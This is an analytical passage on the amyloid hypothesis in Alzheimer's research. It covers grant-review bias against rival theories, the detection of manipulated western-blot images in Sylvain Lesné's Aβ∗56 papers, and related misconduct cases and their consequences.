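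Guth puts more weight on a different regulatory advantage. He argues that once the FDA had accepted plaque removal as a surrogate endpoint, companies had a known route to approval that no rival mechanism could offer. This may have influenced decisions after the agency approved aducanumab in June 2021, but it can't explain the 12 large trials on his list, because all of them had started by the end of 2020.

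Guth's argument about sunk costs is more plausible. An executive who cancels a billion-dollar programme after an ambiguous Phase 2 trial has to explain the waste to investors at once, while one who continues and fails in Phase 3 can blame the biology. But Guth infers this pressure from the public record and cites no minutes or internal documents from the meetings where companies made their decisions.

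The companies developing drugs that block beta-secretase followed one another, and all committed to that target before anyone knew whether blocking it would help patients. By the start dates Guth gives, Merck began testing verubecestat in November 2012, trials of lanabecestat followed in 2014 and 2016, and the elenbecestat trial started in October 2016. Merck didn't stop its first verubecestat trial until February 2017, so the other companies had no Phase 3 failure to learn from when they started theirs. These dates don't fit Guth's statement that the third drug entered Phase 3 after the first two had failed.

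The companies did have one specific warning about the enzyme they were about to block. In 2014 the neuroscientist Robert Vassar pointed out that beta-secretase helps guide growing nerve fibres and keep synapses healthy, so blocking it might do harm. Guth also lists papers from before the trials that proposed rival causes of Alzheimer's, such as infection and inflammation. These are weaker evidence of bad judgement, since the existence of a rival theory doesn't make amyloid less likely to be right.

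Companies that lost confidence in amyloid didn't always move their money to another theory. *Advances in the treatment of Alzheimer's disease* reports that repeated failures led Pfizer to leave Alzheimer's research altogether, while Lilly, Merck and Johnson & Johnson dropped particular approaches, mainly beta-secretase drugs. Companies also choose among diseases, and cancer or obesity may look like a better investment than an untested idea about Alzheimer's.

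## How were researchers with other theories treated?

In June 2019, three months after Biogen stopped its aducanumab trials, the medical news outlet STAT published Sharon Begley's investigation into why Alzheimer's patients still had no drug that slowed the disease. In more than two dozen interviews, scientists whose ideas fell outside the amyloid hypothesis told her that its supporters had for decades influenced which papers top journals printed, who got grants and tenure, and who spoke at conferences, and several called the people in control a "cabal".

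Begley wrote that the amyloid camp was "neither organized nor nefarious", and that its members sincerely thought concentrating on amyloid was the surest way to a drug. If she was right, we still need to explain how people acting separately and in good faith could have shut out their rivals.

### Ruth Itzhaki and the herpes virus

In 1991 Ruth Itzhaki, a molecular neurobiologist at the University of Manchester, found herpes simplex virus type 1, which causes cold sores, in the brains of old people who had died with Alzheimer's. She came to suspect that the virus was a cause of the disease and that plaques were one of its effects. Most adults carry the virus, so finding it in patients was weak evidence, and reviewers had good reason to ask for more. According to Begley, nearly half a dozen journals rejected her paper before the *Journal of Medical Virology* accepted it. In the Distillations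 podcast *The Alzheimer's Copernicus Problem* (2019), Itzhaki recalls that most of those journals dismissed the finding as an artefact.

In 2004 she applied unsuccessfully to the Alzheimer's Association for a Zenith Fellowship, a grant for research that might "challenge the prevailing orthodoxy". One of the four reviewers gave her scores of 10 out of 10. Another gave her 3 on key criteria, arguing that the research would have no impact because there was no conclusive evidence that the virus played a major role. A third called the role of pathogens "a fringe topic".

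The reviewers could fairly have rejected the application because they thought the virus theory unlikely or the proposed experiments poor. But a lack of conclusive evidence was a weak reason to reject it, since new ideas rarely have such evidence and the Association had created the grant to fund them. Calling the topic "fringe" was also a weak reason, because the word only describes how few people work on it.

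Earlier rejections then counted against Itzhaki. In 2010 a reviewer of another proposal objected that very few of her papers had appeared in the most highly regarded journals. One funder turned her down because she had done no animal experiments, though it had refused to fund animal experiments three years earlier. Itzhaki calls this a "vicious circle", in which fewer papers lead to less funding, which leads to fewer papers. Later reviewers could keep it going without being hostile to her theory, because anyone who judges quality by publication record is repeating the judgement of earlier journal reviewers, and may mistake it for independent evidence.

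Itzhaki also says she applied every year to speak at the field's largest annual conference and got only one ten-minute talk, in 2004. George Perry, a neuroscientist and critic of the amyloid hypothesis, was on the programme committee that year and says he had to fight for it. In other years she could only show a poster, and the organisers never listed viruses among the meeting's topics. The field's meetings did allow some disagreement. Alzforum's *International Conference on Alzheimer's Disease 1998* (1998) reported "the continued absence of a clear consensus" on which change in the brain mattered most. Apparently, researchers could dispute the importance of plaques much more easily than they could get the viral theory heard.

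### How one low score sinks a proposal

Panels of mostly outside scientists, called study sections, score grant applications to NIH. The Free Press reports that these panels typically have a dozen members, that journals usually send a paper to about three reviewers, and that a single opponent can stop a project.

When funding is scarce, one low score can keep an unusual proposal from being funded even if most reviewers prefer it. Suppose four reviewers score proposals out of 10. They give an unusual proposal 10, 9, 9 and 2, an average of 7.5, and each gives a conventional proposal 8. Three of the four prefer the unusual proposal, but the conventional one has the higher average. If the funder can support a third of all proposals, both may get money, but if it can support only a tenth, the unusual one probably won't.

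A minority of reviewers could block most proposals that ignored amyloid, even without consulting one another. In a hypothetical case where 30% of reviewers would mark down any such proposal and three reviewers read each one, about two-thirds of these proposals would be marked down by at least one reviewer.

Rachael Neve, whose laboratory was one of the four that identified APP in 1987, reviewed grant applications for the Alzheimer's Association, which asked each pair of reviewers to agree on a score. In her first-person essay, *Rachael Neve* (2022), she says she would give an original proposal without amyloid a 9, and a reviewer who supported amyloid would give it a 1. Splitting the difference produces a 5, which would lose to any proposal that both reviewers thought fairly good. She says some of the reviewers who supported amyloid were angry at the applicants and determined to stop them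 getting money. Her account also shows that the Association appointed doubters as reviewers, and the other reviewer may have thought her 9 just as partisan.

### The advice to find an amyloid collaborator

Neve writes that her own difficulties began after she published a paper with Bruce Yankner in *Science* in 1989. They had made cultured cells produce the last 99 amino acids of APP, the fragment that remains in the membrane after beta-secretase cuts the protein. This fragment killed cells that had begun turning into nerve cells, but Aβ did not. The result suggested that APP could cause the disease through a fragment other than Aβ.

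When Neve tried to renew her NIH grant, the programme officer responsible for it recommended that she add a "pro-amyloid collaborator". The renewal took three years. Neve says she got it only because the same officer secured the money even though her score was too low to qualify.

Accounts of the NIH official's advice to Neve differ. According to The Free Press, he told her that including an amyloid supporter would improve her chances. In Begley's article, he warned that without one she would get no more grants from his institute. On the Distillations podcast, Begley described it as advice to make up some connection to amyloid. A threat would be much more serious than a tip about pleasing reviewers, but in every version the official thought that a link to amyloid would help an application about something else. Although only Neve has described the conversation, it is better evidence than an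 applicant's guess about why a panel turned her down.

Some of her broader claims go too far. She told APM Reports that research on anything but amyloid was "virtually impossible to get funded", but NIH eventually renewed her grant and funded other work on inflammation and tau. She wrote in her essay that at least two dozen trials had cleared amyloid without helping patients, but many of the drugs had cleared very little. Some of the hostility she met also had little to do with theory. Soon after the 1987 discovery, she heard that a prominent Harvard scientist "hated" her because he thought she should have collaborated with him instead of finding the gene on her own.

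### Inside the NIH panels

Zaven Khachaturian, who built the Alzheimer's programme at the National Institute on Aging, made the best-known accusation against the panels. He told Begley that supporters of amyloid had come to "permeate" drug companies, journals and study sections. He told APM Reports that the field was like a religion whose "high priests" led academia and advised industry, until there was "a cabal of people who believe the same thing".

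In an oral history interview, NIH's *Khachaturian, Zaven* (2022), Khachaturian says that when he built the programme he deliberately recruited scientists with opposing views to balance one another. They included Stanley Prusiner, who studied infectious proteins. But Khachaturian left the institute in 1995, so he was a well-informed outsider in the years that followed, when the amyloid drug trials began. He also had his own theory, that ageing nerve cells lose control of their calcium levels, and may have had reasons to resent amyloid's success.

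He also recalls that in the institute's early years, study sections laughed at applications on Alzheimer's, which they saw as attempts to get easy money. These panels were dismissing unfashionable topics well before the amyloid hypothesis became popular.

Perry says a friend on a study section told him that the panel had turned down his application because of his stance against amyloid. A few weeks later, he says, the reviewer responsible came up to him at a meeting and asked why he wrote articles questioning the hypothesis. The friend had been in the room, so this is closer to direct evidence of bias than most of the testimony, but it is second-hand and the friend is unnamed.

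The neuroscientist Nikolaos Robakis also helped discover the APP gene and later turned against the amyloid hypothesis, although its success would have benefited him. He told Begley that he had "definitely lost grants" and that proposals without amyloid were harder to get funded. But he conceded to APM Reports that nobody can know why a particular application fails, which is hard to reconcile with "definitely". NIH has funded him continuously, partly for work unrelated to Alzheimer's. Begley reasonably takes this as a sign that he isn't just bitter, and it also means that an open critic could keep a laboratory running.

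Perry's career also continued, and he became a dean at the University of Texas at San Antonio and a journal editor. AANP's *Amyloid-beta in Alzheimer’s Disease Pathogenesis and Treatment Symposium* (2026), the draft programme for a neuropathologists' meeting in June 2026, gave John Hardy 35 minutes to present the amyloid cascade and Perry ten minutes to respond.

### People who left

Younger scientists were often less able than established ones to survive a few rejections. After a grant review panel scored a proposal from Robakis's laboratory too low to discuss, one of his postdoctoral researchers moved to research on the blood-brain barrier, which he thought was safer. Robakis says this "happened all the time", and that younger colleagues felt pressure to add amyloid to their projects.

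In 2002, the neurophysiologist Malú Tansey gave her first university talk as a faculty member, on inflammation in the brain. A senior colleague stood up and said that inflammation had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. She found this intimidating and later concentrated on Parkinson's disease, though in 2019 she still had two grants to study inflammation in Alzheimer's. One rude remark is weak evidence of suppression, but if similar remarks led many young researchers to focus on other diseases, the field lost them even though no panel had rejected them.

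Researchers with other theories could rarely turn to companies and investors instead, because these took advice from the same academics. A veteran industry scientist told Begley that executives might prefer to fail with an amyloid drug, because they could say that the leading academics had recommended it, whereas a failure with any other kind of drug could damage their careers.

Daniel Alkon, who had failed to interest drug companies in his drug bryostatin, believes the field would be 10 or 15 years ahead without amyloid's dominance. The results for bryostatin don't support such a large claim, since The Free Press reports that patients who took it in a later trial had not improved after 28 weeks.

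Private donors kept some of this work going, including Neve's laboratory, which she says would otherwise have closed in the late 1990s. Cure Alzheimer's Fund's *A Scientist's 10-year Odyssey to Find Funding for Important, Out-of-the-Box Research* (2018) describes how Rob Moir of Massachusetts General Hospital spent a decade seeking money for an unconventional theory about inflammation before the charity gave him $500,000. That may have been enough to keep studying the idea, but it would not have paid for a large drug trial.

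### Was there a cabal?

The leading amyloid researchers rejected the word "cabal". Paul Aisen told Begley, "I don't think I'm part of a cabal", and denied that more openness to other ideas would have brought faster progress. Dennis Selkoe said nobody had purposely tried to stop other approaches. He told The Free Press that funders had turned down some of his amyloid proposals and journals had turned down some of his papers. Rejection is normal in science, and his examples don't show whether researchers with other theories were rejected more often.

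In 2019 Selkoe conceded to Begley that broader research would have put the field further ahead. But around January 2023, after lecanemab succeeded, he told The Free Press that "greater focus" might have brought the breakthrough sooner. Nothing about how reviewers had treated other theories had changed in the meantime, so his statements are best read as judgements about whether the focus on amyloid had worked. Neither is good evidence about whether the competition between theories was fair.

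Other writers repeated the cabal charge, often without Begley's qualification. Scientific American's 2021 opinion article *Alzheimer's, Inc* accused the field's "gatekeepers" of pressing researchers to endorse amyloid, and blamed commercial incentives. According to The Spectator, Charles Piller suggests in his 2025 book *Doctored* that a scientific "mafia" defended the hypothesis and starved other research of money. Later that year the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that the only reason there was no cure was "corruption at NIH", a claim the Alzheimer's Association called false and cruel.

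Hardy, whom Piller names as part of the cabal, replied in Alzforum's *The Bad Medicine of Doctored* (2025) that he had chosen genetics because it requires no assumptions about the cause of a disease, and that he supported amyloid only after the mutations pointed to it. Bart De Strooper, another supposed member, answered that he had no stake in defending the hypothesis. He had criticised the toxic oligomer theory in a 2012 review, and in 2016 he had called a simple cascade from Aβ to dementia incompatible with what doctors see in patients.

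Hardy also complained that *Nature* had asked him to review Piller's book and then declined to publish his review. The *New York Times* never answered a letter defending the field from 25 researchers, including Selkoe, Aisen and De Strooper. These complaints closely resemble those of the amyloid critics. Editors reject most submissions, and the person rejected can rarely tell whether the reason was quality, space or hostility.

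Tansey also signed the letter, which responded to Piller's accusations about fraud. It didn't discuss how panels had treated rival theories, so her signature doesn't contradict her earlier story. Her signing suggests that someone can believe the field was unwelcoming to other ideas without believing it was corrupt.

### Would the proposals have failed anyway?

Almost all the evidence of unfair treatment comes from the researchers who lost out. Begley sought out scientists outside the mainstream, but a journalist who interviewed two dozen amyloid researchers whose work had been rejected would also have heard complaints about foolish reviewers. Some of the rival ideas may have been rejected because they were weak. Guth reports that drugs aimed at tau, inflammation and metabolism also failed in trials. Randall Bateman told APM Reports that the field had tested other targets "continuously since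 the beginning".

Individual cases would be poor evidence of bias against other theories even if that bias were large. Suppose researchers submit 1,000 proposals that don't involve amyloid. Fair panels would fund 150 of them, while biased panels would fund 100, a third fewer. Yet only 50 of the 900 applicants rejected by the biased panels, or one in 18, would have lost their grants because of bias, so most of those who blamed it for their own rejection would be wrong even though the panels were biased.

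The testimony makes it likely that some reviewers marked proposals down for departing from the theory. Itzhaki could point to what reviewers had written, not just her impression of their motives. Neve and Robakis's younger colleagues separately described the same advice or pressure to include amyloid in an application. But the testimony doesn't show how many proposals this affected or how good they were.

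### The records that could settle it

The NIH Center for Scientific Review handles every NIH grant application. To measure bias against other theories, an investigator would need the Alzheimer's applications from the 1990s onwards, including the rejected ones, with each reviewer's scores and research area.

Comparing the scores that different reviewers gave the same application would reveal more than comparing success rates for amyloid and other topics, because a lower success rate could just mean weaker proposals. If amyloid researchers consistently scored rival proposals lower than other reviewers did, the quality of the proposals couldn't explain the gap. The investigator would also have to check whether doubters marked down amyloid proposals in the same way, as Neve's opponents might suspect.

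The later results of funded projects offer another test of whether panels demanded more from rival theories. If they did, only the best of those proposals would have been funded, and the resulting projects should have produced better work on average than amyloid projects with similar scores. Citation counts would be an imperfect measure, since controversial papers may be cited often whatever their quality.

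The investigator would also need a record of funding decisions that departed from the scores, because NIH separates review from funding. Neve's programme officer, for example, rescued a proposal that her reviewers had scored too low. Scientists who change fields before applying for a grant, like Robakis's former postdoctoral researcher, would be harder to count because they never receive a score.

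## How was image manipulation uncovered, and how much did it matter?

In July 2022, Charles Piller reported in *Science* that images in many papers by Sylvain Lesné, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, showed signs of tampering. One of the papers was a famous 2006 study in *Nature* about Aβ∗56, an oligomer of Aβ. The evidence of tampering is strong, but only weak evidence supports the suggestion in some news coverage that fraud had sustained the amyloid hypothesis for 16 years. Even Karl Herrup, who wants the field to abandon the hypothesis, doesn't believe it did.

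### The star protein

In *A specific amyloid-beta protein assembly in the brain impairs memory* (2006), Lesné, Karen Ashe and six colleagues studied mice with a mutant human APP gene. The mice remember normally until about six months old, and their memory fails in middle age, although they haven't lost nerve cells. The team reported an oligomer that built up in the mice's brains as their memory declined. It weighed about 56 kilodaltons, roughly as much as 12 Aβ fragments, so they called it Aβ∗56. Young rats injected with the isolated oligomer became much worse at recalling what they had learned, such as the location of a hidden platform in a maze.

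Many researchers already suspected oligomers, but nobody had shown that any particular one caused memory loss. Ashe, who ran the laboratory where Lesné was a junior researcher, won a major neuroscience prize less than two weeks after the paper came out. By 2022 about 2,300 papers had cited it, according to Piller, and only four reports of basic Alzheimer's research published since 2006 had been cited more often.

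### How to spot a copied band

Much of the evidence for Aβ∗56 came from western blots, a standard way to see which proteins a tissue contains. Researchers grind up the tissue, load each sample into its own lane at the top of a slab of gel, and apply an electric current that pulls the proteins through the gel. Small proteins move through it more easily, so they travel farther than large ones. Antibodies then make the chosen proteins visible as dark bands in each lane. A band's position shows the protein's size, and its darkness shows roughly how much there is. In the disputed figure, each lane came from a mouse of a particular age, and the band for Aβ∗56 was darker in older mice.

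The finished blot is a picture, and anyone with photo software can change it. Copying a band into another lane makes a protein appear where it was absent. An eraser tool can remove an inconvenient band. Splicing joins pieces of different blots, which can make samples look comparable when they aren't. Some splicing is legitimate, for example when researchers cut out irrelevant lanes and mark the join so readers know about it.

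Analysts look for straight edges where the background suddenly changes, unnaturally smooth patches, and the same specks in two places. Real bands vary because protein never flows through a gel exactly the same way twice. Two bands with identical outlines and specks are therefore suspicious, even if someone has flipped or resized one.

Matthew Schrag, the neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University who found the problems, tested one pair of band groups in the *Nature* paper by laying one over the other. He first matched their contrast, size and orientation, then coloured one group red and the other green. Where the two were identical, the overlay turned yellow. He then calculated the correlation between them:

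r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the brightness of the same point in each image, and x̄ and ȳ are the average brightness of each image. A perfect copy gives r = 1, and Schrag's pair had r = 0.98.

A high correlation score isn't enough to show that two bands are duplicates, because most bands are dark in the middle and pale at the edges, so any two will correlate somewhat. Schrag therefore ran the same test on bands that looked different, and their correlation was much lower. An analyst could also find a match by chance, since the pairs tested are ones that already look alike. Matching specks and background grain are better evidence, because they are random and wouldn't be expected to repeat.

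These two groups of bands showed other proteins that appeared later in the mice's lives, not Aβ∗56 itself. But Dennis Selkoe, who examined Schrag's findings for *Science*, also saw "very worrisome" signs of tampering in an image of purified Aβ∗56. That image matters more, because the rat injections prove little about Aβ∗56 unless the injected material was pure.

Image analysis can show that two bands come from the same picture, but not who copied them, why, or what the original blot showed. Ordinary image processing can also leave marks that look like cuts. In defending the paper, Ashe posted original versions of some images on PubPeer, a website where scientists flag possible errors in published work. The originals lacked the cut marks that Schrag had noticed, so those marks were probably harmless. But Schrag and Selkoe thought the same originals showed even more clearly that someone had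 copied bands from neighbouring areas.

### From simufilam to Minnesota

Schrag found Lesné's papers by accident, after a lawyer asked him in August 2021 to examine the research behind simufilam, an experimental Alzheimer's drug from Cassava Sciences. The lawyer represented two neuroscientists who had bet that Cassava's share price would fall. Schrag accepted $18,000 for the work and found apparently altered or duplicated images in dozens of articles. He sent reports to NIH on 34 papers by scientists linked to Cassava, and the lawyer used many of his findings in a petition asking the FDA to pause the drug's trials. The FDA refused in February 2022, saying that a petition was the wrong way to intervene.

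In December 2021 Schrag was searching PubPeer for similar cases and found complaints about blots in papers from *The Journal of Neuroscience*. Three of the papers listed Lesné, whom he had never heard of, as first or senior author. Schrag checked more of Lesné's work and eventually reached the *Nature* paper. He and Elisabeth Bik, an image analyst, identified more than 20 suspect papers, ten of them about Aβ∗56.

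Nobody paid Schrag for the work on Lesné, although he could have received a share of any grant money the government recovered. His financial interests were a good reason to have someone else check his findings, and *Science* spent six months checking them. Bik and a second analyst, Jana Christopher, thought some of the marks might have an innocent explanation but agreed that many images contained duplicates. Christopher also found problems Schrag had missed.

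Selkoe said that at least 12 or 15 of the images had no explanation except manipulation. His opinion carries particular weight because he had promoted the oligomer theory for years and had reason to hope the images were sound. An image from a paper he and Lesné wrote in 2006 also reappeared as new in two of Lesné's later articles.

The evidence about who altered the images is indirect. A former member of Lesné's laboratory told Piller that others often ran the blots but that Lesné prepared the images for publication. Schrag spot-checked papers that Ashe had written without Lesné and found nothing wrong. Denis Vivien, who had worked with Lesné in France, said he had earlier doubted some of Lesné's images and asked students to repeat the experiment. When they couldn't, Vivien withdrew the paper before publication. He said he had no "irrefutable proof" of misconduct, and Lesné denied any. Lesné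 did not answer *Science*'s questions.

### How the institutions responded

Schrag reported his concerns about Lesné to NIH in January 2022 and contacted journals soon afterwards. In May, NIH awarded Lesné a new grant lasting up to five years. The official responsible for the grant, Austin Yang, had co-authored the 2006 paper. Refusing a grant because of an unproven complaint would have been unfair, but NIH could easily have assigned this one to a different official.

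NIH passes credible complaints to the federal Office of Research Integrity, which can tell a scientist's university to investigate and then reviews the result. The process can take years, and few cases end in a public finding. The office made only two findings of misconduct in 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *U.S. ORI's first finding of 2026* (2026).

Journals were also slow to act. *Nature* attached a warning to the paper in July 2022, days after *Science* asked about it, but didn't retract it for another two years. Donna Wilcock, the editor of a leading Alzheimer's journal, said the evidence of manipulation had been "overwhelming" (*Science*, *Researchers plan to retract landmark Alzheimer’s paper containing doctored images*). The *Retraction Note* by Lesné, Koh and colleagues (2024) lists splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool, and adds that the data cannot be verified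 from the surviving records. Six of the eight authors agreed to the retraction. Lesné disagreed, and Yang didn't reply to the editors.

In 2022, two other journals published corrections, which are quicker than retractions. One correction replaced several images that the authors said had been "processed inappropriately". Schrag then found signs of tampering in the replacements.

The University of Minnesota told the Star Tribune in 2023 that it had cleared Lesné of misconduct over the *Nature* paper, according to *Alzheimer's researcher alleged to have doctored images is leaving UMN* (Ingraham, 2025). The retraction doesn't contradict this, because a journal can retract a paper for unreliable data alone, while a misconduct finding under US rules requires proof that someone falsified data intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

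Lesné announced his resignation in February 2025, and the university gave no reason for it. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota Alzheimer's researcher accused of manipulating images resigns* (2025) reports that the university had alerted journals to concerns about the data in four more of his papers and recommended retraction "where appropriate". The investigation had taken two and a half years, according to a *Science* report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2025).

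In 2026, *Neurobiology of Aging* also retracted a 2011 paper that Lesné and Ashe had co-written. The editor found that one of its figures duplicated a figure from the 2006 *Nature* paper (Reed, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2026, *Retraction notice to “Cognitive effects of cell-derived and synthetically-derived Aβ oligomers”*). Piller had reported in 2022 that an image of purified Aβ∗56 appeared in both the *Nature* paper by Lesné and Ashe and a paper they published five years later. If this was the same image, the journal took about four years to act on a public report.

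Such delays aren't unusual. A 2009 paper on a protein said to reduce amyloid wasn't retracted until six years after PubPeer users questioned it, according to The Transmitter's *Alzheimer’s paper retracted over apparent image duplication*.

### Other scientists under suspicion

Journalists often group Lesné's case with several others. The table separates what outside critics alleged from what the scientists' own institutions concluded.

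| Scientist | Allegation | Institution's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sylvain Lesné | Manipulated images in more than 20 papers | No misconduct over the *Nature* paper; concerns about data in four others |
| Hoau-Yan Wang | Manipulated images and suspect data in research behind simufilam | Misconduct in keeping records, according to a leaked report |
| Eliezer Masliah | Manipulated or reused images in 132 papers | Misconduct in two papers |
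| Marc Tessier-Lavigne | Falsified data in several papers | No fraud by him, but manipulated data from his laboratories that he failed to correct |
| Adriano Aguzzi | Suspect images in dozens of papers | Serious errors in seven papers, but no misconduct |

Wang, of the City University of New York, worked with Cassava for 15 years. Cassava has denied any misconduct. By July 2022, journals had retracted seven of the papers Schrag had questioned. One of the seven was about filamin A, the protein that simufilam was supposed to repair. Retraction Watch notes that the FDA petition had criticised this paper.

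In June 2024 a grand jury indicted Wang for allegedly using false data to obtain about $16 million in NIH grants. Prosecutors dropped the case before trial, so no court has decided whether he committed fraud. In September 2024 Cassava agreed to pay $40 million to settle a regulator's charges that it had misled investors about an earlier simufilam trial. It neither admitted nor denied the charges. In November 2024 and March 2025, simufilam failed in the two large trials that Schrag had worried about. The failures show that the drug didn't help patients, but they aren't evidence of fraud, since most honestly researched Alzheimer's drugs have failed too.

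Masliah had the most power. He directed neuroscience at the National Institute on Aging from 2016 to 2024, and his division oversaw nearly $2.6 billion of research a year. According to NIH (2024), the first allegations came in May 2023 and its investigation ended in September 2024. The investigation found that he had reused images and relabelled them as results of different experiments. Piller told Waters, in *Photoshopped Images, Scientific Fraud Derail Quest for Alzheimer’s Treatments*, that analysts had compiled a 300-page dossier on 132 of Masliah's roughly 800 papers.

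NIH's finding covers only two of those papers, but journals have continued to examine the rest. Masliah had 32 retractions by November 2026, including 15 that year, according to Retraction Watch's *Former NIH neuroscientist passes 30 retractions* (2026). Alzforum contacted 39 of his former collaborators, and about half didn't respond. Much of his research concerned alpha-synuclein, a protein that clumps in Parkinson's disease.

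Piller also reported apparent image manipulation in papers by Berislav Zlokovic of the University of Southern California, an authority on stroke and the blood-brain barrier. These are allegations by outside analysts, not findings by a university or a court.

Tessier-Lavigne resigned as president of Stanford University in 2023. Chemistry World's *Stanford president resigns after independent review finds problems with his research* reports that a panel examined 12 of his papers and cleared him of fraud. But the panel found repeated data manipulation in laboratories he had overseen. The Independent's *Stanford president to resign after investigation finds ‘serious flaws’ in research* reports that the panel also concluded he had failed to correct errors decisively when concerns arose, first in 2001 and most recently in 2021.

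The dispute was still going on in August 2026, when Tessier-Lavigne published emails to rebut a new book by Theo Baker, as Prentice (2026) reports in *Former Stanford president Marc Tessier-Lavigne shares emails to dispute scientific misconduct allegations*.

National Review's *Stanford University President Steps Down over Discovery of ‘Manipulation’ of Alzheimers Research* singles out a landmark 2009 paper on Alzheimer's. That paper attributed the death of nerve cells to a fragment of APP other than Aβ, so if it misled anyone, it drew them away from the amyloid hypothesis.

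An institution can confirm errors in a researcher's papers without finding misconduct, as the University of Zurich did with Aguzzi, who studied infectious proteins there until he retired in January 2026. *调查坐实教授19篇论文有问题，校方：不构成科研不端* (Li and Li, 2026) reports that the university examined 36 of his papers and found no proof that he had knowingly published false data or been negligent as a supervisor. Investigators detected most of the problems only with AI image-checking tools, and they decided it would be unfair to judge older papers by what such tools can now reveal. Critics objected that the university hadn't investigated his co-authors.

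### What would the field have looked like without Aβ∗56?

Thomas Südhof, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, makes the strongest case that the 2006 paper did damage. He told Piller that it gave the amyloid and oligomer theories an "important boost" when doubts about them were rising, because it looked like independent confirmation. He thought it had wasted NIH money and researchers' attention. Wilcock recalled that it prompted many others to look for similar oligomers. Bik told Ingraham that it misdirected many studies and gave patients false hope.

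Selkoe and the drug researcher Jeffrey Cummings disagreed. Their *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers*, sent to *Science*, argues that the paper had "minimal, if any, impact" on the amyloid hypothesis. Both had financial ties to companies developing Alzheimer's drugs, and Cummings had advised Cassava. But anyone can easily check their argument by setting the paper aside and seeing what evidence remains.

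Almost all the research behind the amyloid hypothesis is independent of the 2006 paper on Aβ∗56. Researchers had purified Aβ and found the APP and presenilin mutations long before then, and they had already tested the vaccine in its larger trial. The evidence from Down syndrome and the Icelandic variant doesn't depend on Aβ∗56 either.

The oligomer theory is also older than the 2006 paper. Three researchers proposed in 1998 that oligomers could account for the brain damage in Alzheimer's. Charles Glabe, a co-author of the 2006 paper, explained in Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ∗56, Accused of Image Manipulation* that the idea arose because genetics implicated Aβ but plaques matched symptoms poorly. If plaques weren't the cause, some unseen form of Aβ had to be, and "oligomers won by default". Glabe added that explanations adopted out of necessity are always suspicious. His comment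 suggests that the theory came more from a gap in the amyloid hypothesis than from any single experiment.

NIH's spending on oligomer research grew enormously after 2006, as Piller points out. But its total Alzheimer's budget also multiplied over much of that period, and other laboratories were publishing evidence that oligomers were toxic. The timing is consistent with Südhof's view but doesn't show how much of the growth the paper caused.

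### Which drugs depended on it?

No drug that reached a large trial depended on Aβ∗56. Solanezumab, donanemab and the enzyme blockers don't target oligomers. A link to lecanemab or sabirnetug is more plausible, because their developers were targeting soluble clumps, but both drugs came from other research.

In 2001, Lars Lannfelt's group at Uppsala University in Sweden reported that an inherited APP mutation, the Arctic mutation, makes Aβ form large soluble clumps. The group later developed a mouse antibody against such clumps, and lecanemab derives from that antibody. Lannfelt wrote that when he read the 2006 paper, he thought it highly unlikely that a single oligomer could cause all the damage.

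Sabirnetug, formerly called ACU193, came from a mixture of synthetic oligomers that Acumen's founders had described in 1998. Acumen stated that it hadn't used Aβ∗56 to develop the antibody. The company had an interest in distancing its product from the scandal, but its account fits the published dates. Sabirnetug's failure in 2026 therefore didn't result from Lesné's paper, and is evidence about oligomers in general.

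Ashe complained that Piller had confused type 1 Aβ oligomers, which include Aβ∗56, with the type 2 form found in plaques. She said that drug companies had repeatedly targeted type 2 and that no trial had ever targeted type 1. She also said she had warned for over 20 years that drugs aimed at plaques would probably fail. If she is right about the trials, companies can't have chosen the wrong target because of her paper, since they never pursued the one it recommended.

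The paper may still have encouraged companies in a general way by making the amyloid hypothesis look better supported than it was. Nobody can rule that out, because executives don't usually record which papers influenced their decisions. But companies had already committed to amyloid before 2006, and later drug failures gave them much better reasons to reconsider than a retraction would have.

### The cost to other laboratories

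Selkoe and Cummings are less convincing when they write that the field "policed itself". They point out that by 2008 several researchers, including Selkoe, had failed to confirm the finding. Selkoe did publish two papers that year reporting that he couldn't detect Aβ∗56 in human tissue or fluids. But most of those who failed to find it never published their results, and researchers kept citing the paper. Selkoe himself has cited it at least 13 times, though some of those citations may be critical.

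Comments on Alzforum describe several labs' efforts to detect Aβ∗56. A group at the Uniformed Services University spent about a year trying to reproduce the blots. Dominic Walsh, then a close colleague of Selkoe, obtained detailed protocols from Ashe and held conference calls with her to find out what his team was doing wrong. He eventually decided that Aβ∗56 was an artefact, though he didn't suspect dishonesty. Researchers at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf had never clearly detected it either. They recalled that reviewers had repeatedly asked them to show Aβ∗56 in their samples, and wondered who those reviewers were if everyone had doubted the finding all along.

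That recollection is the best evidence against the claim of minimal impact. If reviewers expected a good sample to contain Aβ∗56, honest results could have been harder to publish. One group's experience doesn't show how often this happened.

John Hardy gives a moderate estimate of the damage. In his review of Piller's book *Doctored*, published by Alzforum, he concedes that several laboratories lost time and that attempts to repeat the work wasted several million dollars. But he adds that no major review of the amyloid hypothesis, including his own, cited the paper, and that people at conferences discussed it with deep scepticism. He writes that such papers used to "quietly die".

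But private scepticism helped only the people who heard it. A well-connected researcher could learn from colleagues that nobody could find Aβ∗56, while a student elsewhere had only the *Nature* paper and its thousands of citations to go on. Piller reports that journals often had little interest in negative results, and that researchers were reluctant to contradict a famous colleague. Both problems would have made an honest mistake just as hard to correct as a fraudulent result.

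Researchers still disagree about whether Aβ∗56 exists. Ashe agreed to the retraction partly because newer research from her own laboratory had, she said, reproduced the original findings. Confirmation by an independent laboratory would be much more persuasive. In 2019, her group reported that some bands in earlier blots might be artefacts of the method, and that the apparent Aβ∗56 in human spinal fluid might be other fragments of APP.

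### The argument over *Doctored*

Piller extended his case in 2025 in *Doctored*. In an excerpt, *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure*, he writes that Schrag uncovered fabricated data "instrumental to keeping the amyloid hypothesis supreme" at the expense of other ideas. To judge how common the problem was, Piller downloaded everything about Alzheimer's on PubPeer and looked for influential scientists whose work users had flagged. He ended up with 46 scientists and many hundreds of papers.

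These numbers show that the problem went well beyond Lesné, but they don't measure how common fraud is, because Piller started with papers that had already attracted complaints and then selected well-known authors. He acknowledges that most of the thousands of Alzheimer's researchers are honest and that some of the flagged images may contain innocent errors. Estimating a rate would require checking a random sample of papers.

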